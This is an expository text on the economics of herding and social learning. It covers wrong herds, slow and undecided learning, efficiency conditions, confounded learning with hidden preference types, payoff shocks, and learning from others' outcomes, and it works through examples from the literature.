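Starting from the symmetric prior, each purchase halves the distance between the odds and 1, and the public belief approaches equal probabilities for all three states. People become ever less likely to stay out, and there is a positive chance that nobody ever does. If state 2 is true, the odds are a martingale, so their expected final value equals their starting value of 3/8. They must end at 1 or at 0, so the chance that they end at 1, which is a wrong herd, is 3/8.

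Starting from the other prior, the odds of state 1 rise above 1 after two purchases. From then on, only negative signals close to zero would lead anyone to stay out, and those are equally likely in states 2 and 3. Further purchases therefore leave the odds of state 3 against state 2 at 0.72, while the odds of state 1 keep rising without limit as long as everyone buys. If state 2 is true, someone must eventually stay out, because otherwise people would become certain of a false state.

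Chen proves that learning succeeds from almost every full-support prior outside the cascade set. The exceptions, such as (3, 8, 3)/14, have zero total area. From each of them, some finite sequence of choices makes the odds of states 1 and 3 exactly equal while both are below 1. Even without these exceptions, the outcome depends on the prior. With the same signals and payoffs, about a third of priors start a herd immediately and almost all the others lead to the truth. A public report that moves the belief out of the cascade set could therefore change the long-run outcome.

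Chen's example refutes a conjecture from a working-paper version of Kartik and colleagues' article. The conjecture was that if learning succeeds from some full-support prior with two actions, then for each action there is an endless sequence of choices that has positive probability in every state where that action is better. It would have implied that, with two actions, learning fails from every full-support prior when excludability fails. In the example, when learning succeeds, no endless sequence has positive probability in both state 1 and state 3. Such a sequence would rule out state 2 while leaving the other two possible, and the public belief would have to enter the cascade set on the way. People must therefore learn whether the state is 1 or 3, although they earn the same in both.

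Slight changes to the signals can remove this dependence. If the signals that lead people to stay out are a little more common in state 2 than in state 3, each purchase also raises the odds of state 3. The public belief can then drift towards the cascade set, and learning fails from every full-support prior. If those signals are a little more common in state 3, learning still succeeds from almost every prior outside the cascade set.

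The investors with two actions and normal noise also herd wrongly from every full-support prior, but for a different reason. If states 1, 2 and 3 start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and every investor buys, the public belief moves towards certainty of state 1 and never enters the cascade set. But if the first five investors stay out, the probabilities of states 1 and 3 become almost equal, at 0.139 and 0.132. Two purchases then bring the public belief to 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, and from there everyone buys. Chen proves that some sequence of this kind exists for every full-support prior outside the cascade set. It is an open question whether the same holds for other kinds of noise under which higher signals favour higher states.

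## How does a wrong herd differ from slow or undecided learning?

A population can fail to take the best action, fail to become certain of the state, or succeed at either only after a very long time. Only the first failure is a wrong herd, and the other two often occur without it.

In Smith and Sørensen's example with bounded signals, three populations in four end in a herd on H when H is true. The public belief in H stops at 60 percent in those herds, so people keep choosing correctly without ever becoming certain that they are right. A population whose learning is incomplete may therefore still act correctly. Some populations must herd on the wrong action, though, because beliefs are calibrated, which means that four in ten herds at a 60 percent belief are mistaken.

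Complete learning means that people become certain of the true state, and adequate learning means only that they come to earn as much as if they knew it. When there are just two states and each has its own best action, the two kinds of learning always occur together. With more states, adequate learning can occur without complete learning. For example, restaurant B might be better than A because of its cook or because of its fish. Diners who have ruled out A will eat at B either way and may never learn which reason is true. Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish learning the truth from taking the correct action.

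### A population that stays undecided

Learning can also stop before anyone leans towards the false state. Suppose matching the state pays 1, a mismatch pays 0, and a third, safe action pays 1 - ε in both states. Private beliefs in H range from 2/5 to 2/3, and the prior is even.

Even with the strongest signals, the first person can expect at most 2/3 from choosing H and at most 3/5 from choosing L. If ε is at most 1/3, the safe action yields at least 2/3, so she takes it whatever her signal. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal, q stays at 1/2, and everyone after her also takes the safe action. Each of them gets ε less than they would if they knew the state, although pooling a few hundred signals would almost certainly identify it.

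The safe action can still be good for the population. Smith and Sørensen's bounded example has the same range of private beliefs but no safe action, and late choosers there are right 62.5 percent of the time on average. A safe payoff of 2/3 or more therefore leaves them better off, even though it stops all learning.

A survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example in which adding a middle option makes late choosers worse off. The state is 0 or 1, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between their action and the state. If people can choose only 0 or 1, the first person's expected loss is 0.3. Late choosers expect to lose only about 0.16, because people reveal their signals until one action is two choices ahead of the other. Adding the option 1/2 reduces the first person's expected loss to 0.25, so she takes it whatever her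 signal, and everyone after her also loses 0.25. If signals are right only 51 percent of the time, everyone chooses the middle option even when there are 49 evenly spaced options.

An undecided population can also be harder to dislodge than a wrong herd. In a wrong herd, the public belief stops at the edge of the cascade set or a little beyond, whereas in an undecided population it may start deep inside. If ε is 0.1, everyone takes the safe action whenever the public belief in H is between 14 and 82 percent. With an even prior, a public report in favour of H must then be right more than 82 percent of the time before anyone uses her own signal. If ε is 0.3, a report that is right 54 percent of the time is enough.

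Whether to call this a wrong herd depends partly on the purpose. Chen's "incorrect herding" includes it, and that broad definition suits questions about welfare, because a certain loss of 0.3 equals the average loss from a 30 percent chance of losing 1.

A narrower definition requires people to settle on an action that would be right in the false state. This separates wrong herds from cases where people settle on the safe action. Everyone who takes the safe action knows that she is giving up exactly ε, while someone in a herd on L with a public belief of 2/3 cannot tell whether she is losing everything or nothing. The wide definition also covers populations that lean towards the truth. For example, with ε at 0.1 and a prior of 70 percent on H, people still take the safe action when H is true, and it would be odd to say that belief in L had misled them. The narrow definition is better for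 explaining how people follow others into error, and "undecided" describes the safe-action case more accurately.

### Wrong herds that end

When private beliefs are unbounded, everyone chooses correctly from some point on, but temporary wrong herds may form first. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, call learning efficient if the expected number of wrong choices in an endless line of people is finite. Learning can be inefficient even if every such line has finitely many wrong choices, because the average across lines can still be infinite.

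The unbounded example from earlier, in which private beliefs are uniform between 0 and 1 when averaged over the two states, shows how. Let H be true. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in the supplement to their paper, show that the chance that the first n people all choose L is

[(2n)! / (2^(2n) × (n!)²)]²,

which is close to 1/(πn) for large n. The expected number of wrong choices before the first right one is the sum of these chances over all n, and that sum is infinite.

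The expected number of wrong choices grows slowly. Over the first n people it is about (ln n)/π + 0.07, or 2.3 in a line of a thousand and 4.5 in a line of a million. In three populations out of four, the first person chooses correctly. Later wrong runs are also uncommon, because each choice of H brings the public belief in H to at least a half (the overturning principle). From there, the chance that nobody errs again is at least 64 percent. The average number of wrong runs is therefore below 0.6.

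The average number of mistakes is infinite because a few wrong herds last extremely long. A wrong herd that has held from the start for n people has about an even chance of holding for another n, because each choice of L raises the strength of signal that a dissenter needs. *Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) describes the same effect in correct herds. As the public belief approaches the truth, fewer people go against it, so people learn less from each choice.

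### How long the population takes to learn

Another measure is the time to learn, the first place in line from which everyone chooses correctly. It can be long even without a long wrong herd. If only the thousandth person errs, the time to learn is 1,001, even though only one person chose wrongly.

Smith and Sørensen had already asked about this time in the 1996 working paper of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*. According to *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017), the working paper contains an example in which the mean time is infinite overall but finite in one of the two states. In his thesis of the same year, Sørensen conjectured that the overall mean is always infinite. Both Hann-Caruthers and colleagues and Rosenberg and Vieille later disproved the conjecture, according to *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in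 Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023).

Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that the speed of learning depends on how common very strong signals are. They measure public confidence by the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. If people could see each other's signals, this measure would grow in proportion to the number of people. When people see only choices, it always grows more slowly, though for some signals only slightly.

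With normally distributed signals, the log-likelihood ratio of the public belief grows in proportion to the square root of ln n, where n is the number of people who have acted. To double the ratio, n must grow to about n⁴, for example from a hundred people to a hundred million. The mean time until people stop choosing the wrong action is infinite.

The expected time to learn is finite for signals with much thicker tails. Suppose the chance that a signal's log-odds exceed x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x. A signal with odds of at least a million to one is then half as common as one with odds of at least a thousand to one. Public log-odds grow with the square root of n, so doubling them takes four times as many people. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that, for every kind of signal, populations rarely switch many times between the two actions. If learning takes a long time, there must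 therefore be at least one long run of identical choices, and such runs are very unlikely before learning is complete when signals have tails this thick.

### When the expected number of mistakes is finite

Rosenberg and Vieille give an exact condition. Let S(x) be the share of people, averaged over the two states, whose private belief in H is above 1 - x. When H is true, the expected number of wrong choices is finite if and only if

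∫ dx/S(x), taken from 0 to 1, is finite.

The integral can be roughly explained, although Pei (2022) complains in *The Efficiency of Social Learning* that it lacks an obvious economic interpretation. During a long run of L choices, the public belief q in H is small and falling. The next person breaks the run if her private belief in H is above 1 - q. Signals that strong occur almost only in state H, where their frequency is about 2S(q). Each further choice of L therefore lowers q by about 2qS(q), so about dq/(2qS(q)) people choose L while q falls by a small amount dq.

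But few wrong runs get that far. If a run leaves only a 1 percent belief in H, it must be about a hundred times rarer in state H than in state L. So the chance that a wrong run lasts until the belief falls to q is roughly proportional to q. Multiplying this chance by the number of people cancels q and leaves dq/(2S(q)). Summing over all q gives the integral, apart from a constant.

With uniform private beliefs, S(x) = x. The integral of 1/x down to zero is infinite, so learning is inefficient. More generally, Brandl and colleagues note that if S(x) shrinks like x^k near zero, learning is efficient when k is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. The chance that the first n choices are all wrong then shrinks like 1/n^(1/k).

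If the average density of private beliefs is proportional to 1/√(p(1 - p)), then k = 1/2, and about 6.4 percent of people are more than 99 percent sure of H from their own signal, compared with 1 percent under uniform beliefs. The integral is about 2.9, and the chance of n wrong choices in a row shrinks like 1/n². With normal signals that have the same variance in both states, S(x) shrinks faster than any power of x, so learning is inefficient. This is a serious limitation because economists use normal signals widely.

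The condition can hold in one state and fail in the other. In the supplement, Rosenberg and Vieille consider normal signals that have the same mean in both states but a larger variance in L. Very high and very low signals then both favour L, and can do so arbitrarily strongly. If L is true, people always end up choosing L, but the expected number of mistakes is finite only if the variance in L is more than twice the variance in H. Signals can favour H only to a limited degree. With standard deviations of 1 in H and 1.5 in L, for instance, no private belief in H exceeds 60 percent. A population that corrects its mistakes quickly when L is true can therefore end in a permanent wrong herd when H is true.

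### Slow learning lies next to permanent error

Arieli and colleagues study people who interpret their own signals correctly but misjudge how common strong signals are among others. Let k be the true exponent and k' the exponent people assume for everyone else. During a wrong run, the private belief needed to dissent approaches certainty, and the gap shrinks like n^(-1/k'). When H is true, the chance of a signal strong enough to end a run of people choosing L therefore shrinks like n^(-k/k').

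If people correctly judge how well informed others are, the chance of dissent shrinks like 1/n, which is just slow enough to guarantee a dissenter. If people overestimate how informed others are (k' below k), they trust the crowd too much and the chance shrinks faster, so a wrong herd can last forever despite unbounded signals.

Slightly underrating others has the opposite effect. If k' is above k by less than 1, people dissent more often, and learning becomes efficient whatever the value of k. Each person chooses a little less well than she could, but later people learn more from her choice. If k' is above k by 1 or more, people follow their own signals so often that even a correct herd never lasts.

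### Seeing less of the past

Rosenberg and Vieille also find that, under mild conditions on the signals, learning is efficient when people see only the previous choice if and only if it is efficient when they see all earlier choices. With uniform private beliefs, the expected number of mistakes is infinite in both cases.

The expected wait for the first right choice is finite, though, when each person sees only the previous choice. Someone who sees a single choice of L cannot tell how long the run behind it is, so she is less swayed by it than someone who has watched the whole run, and more likely to break the run.

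Learning becomes much slower if each person sees one earlier choice picked at random. Under a mild condition on the signals, Rosenberg and Vieille show that it is then always inefficient, because early mistakes stay in the pool from which everyone samples. The expected numbers of wrong choices with uniform private beliefs are as follows:

| What each person sees besides her own signal | Among the first thousand people | Among the first million people |
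|---|---|---|
| All earlier signals | fewer than 4 | fewer than 4 |
| The previous choice | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| One random earlier choice | 94 | 57,000 |
| Nothing | 250 | 250,000 |

Learning is equally inefficient in the second and third rows by the formal criterion. But for a population of any realistic size, seeing the previous choice is nearly as good as seeing every signal, while the millionth person in line still chooses wrongly about 5 percent of the time when people sample at random. The population is neither in a wrong herd nor undecided, because most people choose correctly and the error rate keeps falling.

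### Telling a slow correction from a permanent error

In a 1996 review that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, the economist Douglas Gale pointed out that very slow learning may look the same as learning that has stopped. Vives describes Gale's own model, in which people decide in turn whether to invest in a project whose value is the sum of everyone's signals, and each signal is uniform between -1 and 1. The first person invests if her signal is above 0. If she invests, the second person invests if his signal is above -1/2, and if both invest, the third does so if hers is above -3/4. After ten investments in a row, the chance that the next person stays out is only 1 in 2,048. This is not a cascade, because a low enough signal would still keep that person out, but few observers would see that happen.

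In an example from Brandl and colleagues, one signal in a thousand reveals the state outright and the rest are right two thirds of the time. If the first person is wrong, everyone copies her until somebody receives a revealing signal, which takes an average of a thousand people. After a hundred people, nine in ten of these wrong herds are still intact. If no signal ever reveals the state, all wrong herds last for ever. Until the first dissent, the temporary and permanent herds produce exactly the same choices.

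Learning is efficient in the population with revealing signals because the expected number of mistakes is finite. But that number is about 333, while a million people with uniform private beliefs who see only the previous choice make an average of 12 mistakes in total. Whether the expected number is finite is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a herd will do in a population of limited size.

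Watching one herd for longer helps only a little. If a thousand people in a row choose the same action, an observer can be fairly confident that the rate of dissent is below about 0.3 percent, but not that it is zero. To tell whether the herd is wrong, she also needs to know which action is best, since a correct herd produces the same unbroken run.

Better evidence would come from observing many separate populations that face the same known state and tracking the share in which everyone has chosen wrongly so far. If that share levels off above zero as more people choose, as it does with Smith and Sørensen's bounded signals, some wrong herds are probably permanent. If it keeps falling, as it does with uniform private beliefs, learning is probably just slow.

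An experimenter could also ask people what they would choose after each possible signal. If nobody would leave the crowd after any of them, the herd is a cascade for those signals. The reaction to a dissenter may also reveal a cascade, because people in a cascade can treat the dissent as a mistake. This reaction does not distinguish slow learning from a limit cascade, because a dissenter's choice has a large effect in both.

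None of these methods works well if the signals that would correct the error are very rare. If one signal in a thousand reveals the state, 30 percent of populations are still in an unbroken wrong herd after a hundred people, compared with 33 percent if none does. An experimenter would need well over a thousand populations to detect that difference reliably.

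## What is confounded learning, and how does it differ from a wrong herd?

In almost all the models so far, people want the same thing, so an unexpected choice points to an unexpected signal or a mistake. Smith and Sørensen drop this assumption in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, where different types of people want different things. Everyone knows how common each type is, but nobody can see which type an earlier person belonged to. An unexpected choice may then reflect a strong signal or unusual tastes, and learning can stop even though people are still using their private signals.

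### Drivers to Houston and Dallas

Smith and Sørensen's example is a Texas highway with a high road and a low road. In state H, drivers to Houston should take the high road and drivers to Dallas the low road. In state L, it is the other way round. Seventy percent of drivers are going to Houston. A newcomer sees which road each earlier driver took, but not where that driver was going.

About 70 percent of the drivers take the high road if they are nearly certain of H, and about 30 percent do if they are nearly certain of L. A newcomer without a strong signal can learn from either pattern. She should follow the majority if she is going to Houston and take the emptier road if she is going to Dallas. Both patterns are type-specific herds, in which everyone of the same type takes the same action. Such a herd is wrong if each type has settled on the road that is worse for it.

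Between these extremes, she may learn nothing from the traffic. Suppose that at some public belief, 60 percent of Houston drivers take the high road in state H and 54 percent in state L, while 30 percent of Dallas drivers take it in state H and 44 percent in state L. Every driver uses her signal, and drivers of each type take a road more often when it is the right one for them. But the high road carries 51 percent of the traffic in both states, so no amount of traffic can reveal the state.

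### The confounding equation

A public likelihood ratio l* is confounding if private signals still affect choices there and, for every action a,

Pr(a | H, l*) = Pr(a | L, l*).

By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the public odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. At l* the ratio is 1 whichever action is chosen, so the odds don't change. With two actions, one equation is enough, because the probabilities of the two actions add up to 1 in each state. The equation also holds in a cascade, so the definition also requires that private signals still affect choices.

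In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) credit Smith and Sørensen with introducing confounding to models of this kind and name McLennan (1984), Bala and Goyal (1995) and Piketty (1995) as precursors.

### An example with two types

Smith and Sørensen add a second type to their bounded example, in which private beliefs in H range from 2/5 to 2/3. The usual type earns 1 for choosing action 2 in state H or action 1 in state L. The contrary type earns v for choosing action 1 in state H and 1 for choosing action 2 in state L. Wrong choices earn nothing. Suppose v is 2 and 80 percent of people are of the usual type.

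A usual person takes action 1 if her own odds of L against H are above 1. A contrary person takes it if her odds are below 2. Signals therefore affect usual people's choices when l is between 2/3 and 2, and contrary people's choices when l is between 4/3 and 4. Where these ranges overlap, the probabilities of action 1 are as follows:

| Who is choosing | In state H | In state L |
|---|---|---|
| Usual person | (3l - 2)/(2l) | (9l² - 4)/(8l²) |
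| Contrary person | (4 - l)/(2l) | (16 - l²)/(8l²) |
| Person of unknown type | 1.1 - 0.4/l | 7/8 |

The last row weights the types by 80 and 20 percent. With these shares, the probability in state L happens to be 7/8 throughout the overlap. Confounding therefore requires

1.1 - 0.4/l = 7/8,

which gives l = 16/9, or a public belief in H of 0.36.

At that belief, 93.8 percent of usual people take action 1 in state H and 96.7 percent in state L. Among contrary people, 62.5 percent take it in state H and 50.8 percent in state L. The contrary type responds four times as strongly to the state but is a quarter as common, so the differences cancel.

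Suppose H is true and someone takes action 2 at this belief. There is a 40 percent chance that she is a usual person with a strong signal for H, and a 60 percent chance that she is a contrary person whose signal favours L. If others could see her type, l would fall from 1.78 to 0.94 for a usual person and rise to 2.33 for a contrary person. Because they cannot, l stays at 1.78.

### Where the population ends up

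With an even prior, l starts at 1. The first person raises it to 1.17 by taking action 1 or lowers it to 0.75 by taking action 2. In this example, higher odds before an action always lead to higher odds after it. Since the odds do not move at 16/9, they can never rise above that value if they start below it. For the same reason, they cannot fall below 2/3, where usual people all take action 2 and contrary people all take action 1. No value between these two is stationary, so l must converge to one of them.

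If H is true, l is a martingale and its average must stay at 1. The probability x of the herd at 2/3 therefore satisfies

(2/3)x + (16/9)(1 - x) = 1,

which gives x = 0.7. This herd is right for both types, so the population ends in a right herd with probability 0.7 and in confounded learning with probability 0.3.

If L is true, the same herd is wrong for both types. The martingale is now 1/l, so the probability y of the wrong herd satisfies

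(3/2)y + (9/16)(1 - y) = 1.

This gives y = 7/15, or about 47 percent, and leaves 8/15 for confounded learning. The population cannot reach the right herd, because l would have to rise to 4 and it cannot pass the confounding belief.

These probabilities follow from the model's equations and are not observed frequencies. They depend on the starting belief:

| Prior belief in H | If H is true | If L is true |
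|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Right herd 70%, confounding 30% | Wrong herd 47%, confounding 53% |
| 1/3 | Wrong herd 10%, confounding 90% | Right herd 20%, confounding 80% |

The confounding belief is calibrated, as the beliefs in a herd are. In each row, H is true in 36 percent of the populations that end at that belief.

Under confounded learning, most people can still choose wrongly. If H is true, action 2 is best for usual people, yet only 6 percent of them take it at the confounding belief. Counting both types, 82.5 percent of people choose wrongly if H is true, compared with 12.8 percent if L is true. So people who keep using their signals may do almost as badly as people in a wrong herd, where everyone chooses wrongly.

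Making types visible would remove the confounding, but wrong herds could still occur. From an even prior, l would then settle at either 2/3 or 4. By the martingale property, a wrong herd occurs with probability 0.1 in state H and 0.6 in state L. Hidden types therefore prevent some wrong herds, but also many right ones.

In practice, people may know more than these drivers do about the tastes of those they watch, because friends often resemble one another, a tendency called homophily. In *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, Lobel and Sadler (2016) find that when connections in a network are sparse, diverse preferences harm learning and homophily can substantially improve it.

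### Why beliefs settle there

A confounding belief is stationary, but it would matter little if populations near it moved away. Smith and Sørensen also prove that, except in degenerate cases, it is locally stable, which means that a population whose public belief comes close enough has a positive probability of converging to it.

The martingale property explains why. When l is close to 16/9, a choice of action 1 shrinks the gap to about 74 percent of its size, and a choice of action 2 multiplies it by 2.8. The choices have probabilities of about 7/8 and 1/8. The average factor is therefore

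(7/8) × 0.743 + (1/8) × 2.8 = 1,

as it must be if the expected value of l is not to change. But successive factors multiply, and seven choices of action 1 with one of action 2 give

0.743^7 × 2.8 = 0.35.

A typical run of eight people thus removes about two thirds of the gap. In the long run, any two unequal positive factors with an average of 1 likewise shrink whatever they multiply.

Convergence to the confounding belief is likely but not certain, because an unlucky run of action 2 can still move the population away from it. If H is true and l has reached 1.7, the population ends at the confounding belief with probability 0.93, and otherwise in the right herd.

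In this example, the trap between 2/3 and 16/9 already guarantees that confounding happens with positive probability. Local stability matters more where beliefs can jump past a stationary point or where there are several such points. Not every model has it. Danenberg and Wolitzky find unstable confounding beliefs when people see others' outcomes instead of their choices.

### When confounding can occur

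Confounding requires at least two types with opposed preferences, meaning that one type prefers an action in state H and the other prefers it in state L. If every type favoured action 2 more in state H, every type would also take it more often in state H, and the types' behaviour could not cancel out. Differences in degree are not enough, so cautious and bold investors who both want to buy only when an asset is good cannot confound one another's choices, however much evidence the cautious ones demand.

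Opposed types must also differ in how much evidence they need. If v were 1 in the example, both types would switch actions at the same odds. They would respond equally strongly to the state but in opposite directions, so the more common type would always dominate. Only an exact 50-50 split would produce confounding, and it would do so at every belief where signals matter.

With v at 2, there must be a confounding belief if signals are bounded. When l is just above 4/3, almost all contrary people take action 1 in either state, so choices mainly reflect what usual people know. When l is just below 2, almost all usual people take action 1 in either state, so choices mainly reflect what contrary people know. The direction of the evidence must therefore reverse somewhere in between, whatever the shares of the two types, as long as both exist. Smith and Sørensen prove a general version for two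 actions and two opposed types. Except in special cases, a confounding belief exists if private beliefs are bounded and vary continuously, and both types use their signals over some common range of public beliefs.

With unbounded signals, both types use their signals at every belief short of certainty, so one of them may dominate throughout. Smith and Sørensen show that a confounding belief still exists if the opposed types' preferences differ enough and the extreme signals are common enough. Their unbounded example, with densities 2p and 2(1 - p), makes this condition concrete. With 80 percent usual people, the two types' responses to the state cancel when

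0.8/(1 + l)² = 0.2v/(v + l)².

This equation has a positive solution only if v is above 4 or below 1/4. When v is 2, it has none, and the population learns the truth. When v is 16, taking square roots gives (16 + l)/(1 + l) = 2, so l = 14, which is a public belief in H of 1/15.

Starting from an even prior, l then stays between 0 and 14 and must converge to one of them. If H is true, the martingale property implies a probability of 1/14 for confounding and 13/14 for learning the truth. If L is true, l cannot converge to 0, because that would make people certain of the false state, so confounding is certain. The public belief in the true state then stops at 93 percent, and about 6 percent of people go on choosing wrongly indefinitely.

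So unbounded signals rule out wrong herds with any number of types, but they do not guarantee that people learn the truth, or even that they all eventually choose correctly. Learning fails here for a different reason than in a wrong herd. Very strong signals keep arriving and people keep acting on them, but others cannot tell whether an action came from a usual person with a signal for H or a contrary person with a signal for L.

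If there are only finitely many possible signals, confounding happens only by coincidence, and a small change in the parameters would remove it. This is because the share of people taking each action stays constant as the public belief changes, except for occasional jumps, so the shares in the two states are unlikely to be exactly equal. With continuous signals, the shares change smoothly and can cross.

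Confounding is also exceptional with unbounded beliefs and more than two actions. If people use three actions, the probabilities of two of them must match across the states, and the third then matches automatically. That gives two equations for the single unknown l, and they rarely have a common solution. With bounded beliefs, having more than two actions is less of an obstacle, because people may use only two of them at a given belief. Smith and Sørensen describe this outcome in the paper's abstract, with each type forever split between two actions.

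### How it compares with a wrong herd

In a wrong herd, learning stops because people's choices depend little or not at all on their signals. In confounded learning, choices do depend on signals, but learning stops because observers cannot infer the signals from the choices.

| | Wrong herd | Confounded learning |
|---|---|---|
| Use of private signals | Signals stop changing choices, or do so ever more rarely | Signals go on changing some people's choices |
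| Agreement within a type | Everyone of the same type takes the same action | People of the same type go on splitting between actions |
| Unbounded signals | Rule it out | Allow it if opposed types differ enough |
| New public information | May break the herd, though a cascade can absorb weak news | Moves the belief and restarts learning, which may return to the same point |

An observer who knows how common the types are can also learn from the share of people taking each action. In the worked example, if each type has settled on one action, either 80 or 20 percent of people take action 1 in the long run. In confounded learning, 87.5 percent do. The observer can therefore use the share to tell which outcome has occurred, but in confounded learning cannot use it to tell the state.

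Confounded learning looks more like a wrong herd when contrary people are rare. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the population, with the other parameters unchanged. The confounding value of l is then about 1.99, almost exactly where the herd on action 1 would be if there were no contrary people. If H is true and the prior is even, the population ends up there with probability 0.25, and 99.7 percent of usual people then take the wrong action. Without contrary people, the population would end in a wrong herd with the same probability, which for most practical purposes is equally bad.

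However, they differ in how people respond to dissent. When everyone has the same preferences, a single choice of action 2 near the edge of the herd halves l, because only a strong signal could explain it. When 1 percent of people have opposite preferences, l stays at 1.99 after the same choice, because about two thirds of those who choose action 2 there belong to that minority.

A single public report can move a confounded population into a right herd or a permanent wrong herd, even if the report is more likely right than wrong. In the original example, with l at 16/9 and H true, suppose the report is right 60 percent of the time. A report for H lowers l to 1.19, and the population then reaches the right herd with probability 0.53 and otherwise returns to the confounding belief. A report for L raises l to 2.67 and leads to a wrong herd with probability 0.4. Overall, the population ends in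 a right herd 32 percent of the time, in a wrong herd 16 percent of the time, and back at the confounding belief 52 percent of the time.

### Confounding under payoff shocks

Confounding depends on an exact balance between the types, and Wang shows in *Fragility of Confounded Learning* that small, recurring changes in payoffs usually destroy it. In the model, one type wants to match the state and the other wants to mismatch it. In each period, with a fixed probability, a shock adds an amount c, which may be negative, to the payoff from one action. Everyone sees whether a shock has occurred and remembers the earlier ones. One of Wang's examples is a restaurant dish that tastes worse in winter.

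A public belief can now be stationary only if choices are uninformative both with and without the shock. Wang divides the stationary beliefs short of certainty into three classes:

- At a confounded belief, both types use their signals whether or not there is a shock, and their responses to the state cancel in both cases.
- At a herding belief, neither type uses its signals in either case.
- At a mixed belief, the responses cancel in one case and neither type uses its signals in the other.

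If only one type uses its signals, nothing can cancel its response, so choices are informative and the belief moves.

A confounded belief must therefore solve two equations with one unknown. Wang proves that, for almost all continuous signal distributions and almost all sizes of shock, no belief solves both. A mixed belief could preserve the original confounding if the shock were large enough to make both types ignore their signals, but a small shock cannot have this effect. Wang notes that a population without shocks can have uncountably many confounding beliefs, yet almost any small recurring shock removes them all.

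In the worked example, a bonus of only 0.02 for action 1 moves the confounding value of l from 1.78 to 1.73. If l is at 1.78 when the bonus is on offer, 90.0 percent of people take action 1 in state H and 89.3 percent in state L. This difference makes each choice slightly informative, and because the bonus keeps returning, the population cannot stay at 1.78.

Wang shows that learning is complete for almost all signals and shocks when signals are unbounded, because certainty of the truth is then the only stationary belief that people can reach.

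With bounded signals, the herding beliefs remain, and removing the confounding can make wrong herds more common. In the worked example with the recurring 0.02 bonus, a population with an even prior must end in one of the two type-specific herds. The martingale property then implies that the probability of a wrong herd is about 0.10 in state H, where none was possible without the bonus. In state L, the probability rises from 0.47 to 0.57. The remaining populations reach the right herd, which was impossible in state L without the bonus.

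## What happens when people see others' results instead of their choices?

Confounding can arise even when everyone wants the same thing, if people see how others' choices turned out but not what they chose. For example, a farmer may see her neighbour's harvest without knowing how he planted, or a parent may hear which children fell ill without knowing which had the vaccine. Danenberg and Wolitzky study this problem in a model with two states and two actions, where people receive a payoff for matching their action to the state.

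People choose actions one after another, with private signals that vary continuously in strength. Each action produces outcome 1 or outcome 0, and everyone who chooses later sees the outcome but not the action. Let P(a, s) be the probability that action a produces outcome 1 in state s. People know these probabilities, none of which is 0 or 1. For each action, the probability differs between the states.

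### Why a cascade no longer stops learning

A predictable choice teaches nothing when people see only choices. When they see results, it helps, because everyone knows which action produced each result.

Suppose farmers choose between planting methods H and L, which suit soil types H and L respectively. The right method gives a good harvest three times in four, and the wrong one gives a good harvest once in four. Private beliefs range from 0.25 to 0.75. The soil is type H, but the public odds have reached 10 to 1 in favour of L, so all farmers use method L regardless of their private signals. Three harvests in four then fail, and each failure multiplies the odds on L by (1/4)/(3/4), or one third. Two failures in a row lower the odds to about 1.1, and farmers start using their signals again. If they could see only each other's methods, this cascade would last forever.

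A permanent wrong herd is therefore impossible in this model, even with weak signals. The public odds l are still a martingale and must converge, but they cannot settle short of certainty during a cascade because new results keep changing them. Learning can stop only at a confounding belief, where each outcome is equally likely in both states.

This argument fails if the results of some action do not depend on the state. *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) gives an example in which people see both choices and payoffs. Everyone knows that project Z pays 1, and that project Y pays either 2 or 0, with an average slightly below 1. If the first person's signal is against Y, she chooses Z. If the second person's signal favors Y, the two signals cancel and he is back at the prior, which favors Z. He therefore chooses Z too, as does everyone after him. Since Z always pays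 1, their payoffs give no information about Y.

Suppose Y has a 45 percent chance of being good and signals are right 60 percent of the time. If Y is good, this permanent wrong herd forms with probability 0.4. If people saw only choices, the probability would be 0.53, as in the restaurant example, because a single trial of Y would not reveal its value.

People can also settle too early when both options are uncertain. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an example in which action a pays either 1 or -1, action b pays either 2 or -2, and one trial reveals an action's payoff to everybody. If a pays 1, people may keep choosing it and never learn that b would have paid 2.

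In *Taking the road less traveled by*, Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) find that when people learn about past payoffs, wrong cascades can break without outside news, but some last forever. Communication can make decisions less accurate on average because, as Cao and Hirshleifer explain, payoff news can start a cascade sooner, before early choosers have revealed much about their signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Le, Subramanian and Berry in which more precise customer reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely.

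### Match and oppositional confounding

Danenberg and Wolitzky prove that, apart from relabelling, only two arrangements of the outcome probabilities allow a confounding belief. In match confounding, each action is more likely to produce outcome 1 in the state it suits:

P(L, L) > P(L, H) and P(H, H) > P(H, L).

In the farming example, outcome 1 is a good harvest. It suggests that the farmer chose the right method, but her neighbours do not know which method she chose. If they are nearly certain that she used L, her success is evidence for L, and likewise for H. At exactly one public belief between these extremes, it is evidence for neither. This holds however strong the private signals are.

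In oppositional confounding, the state and the action push the outcome in opposite directions, and the action has the larger effect:

P(H, L) < P(H, H) < P(L, L) < P(L, H).

In the vaccination example, state H means that a disease is highly infectious, action H is to vaccinate, and outcome 1 is that the child falls ill. Vaccinating is the better choice only in state H. A low rate of illness may mean that the disease is mild, or that it is highly infectious and most parents have vaccinated. The model leaves out the protection that vaccinated children give to others. A confounding belief exists in this example only if private signals are informative enough.

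### When a good harvest carries no news

Return to the farmers and suppose the public belief is exactly even. With private beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75, spread as in the paper's example, a farmer chooses the right method with probability 0.625, whichever soil she has. Her chance of a good harvest is therefore

0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.5625

in both states. Neither a good harvest nor a bad one moves the public belief, so the next farmer faces the same problem.

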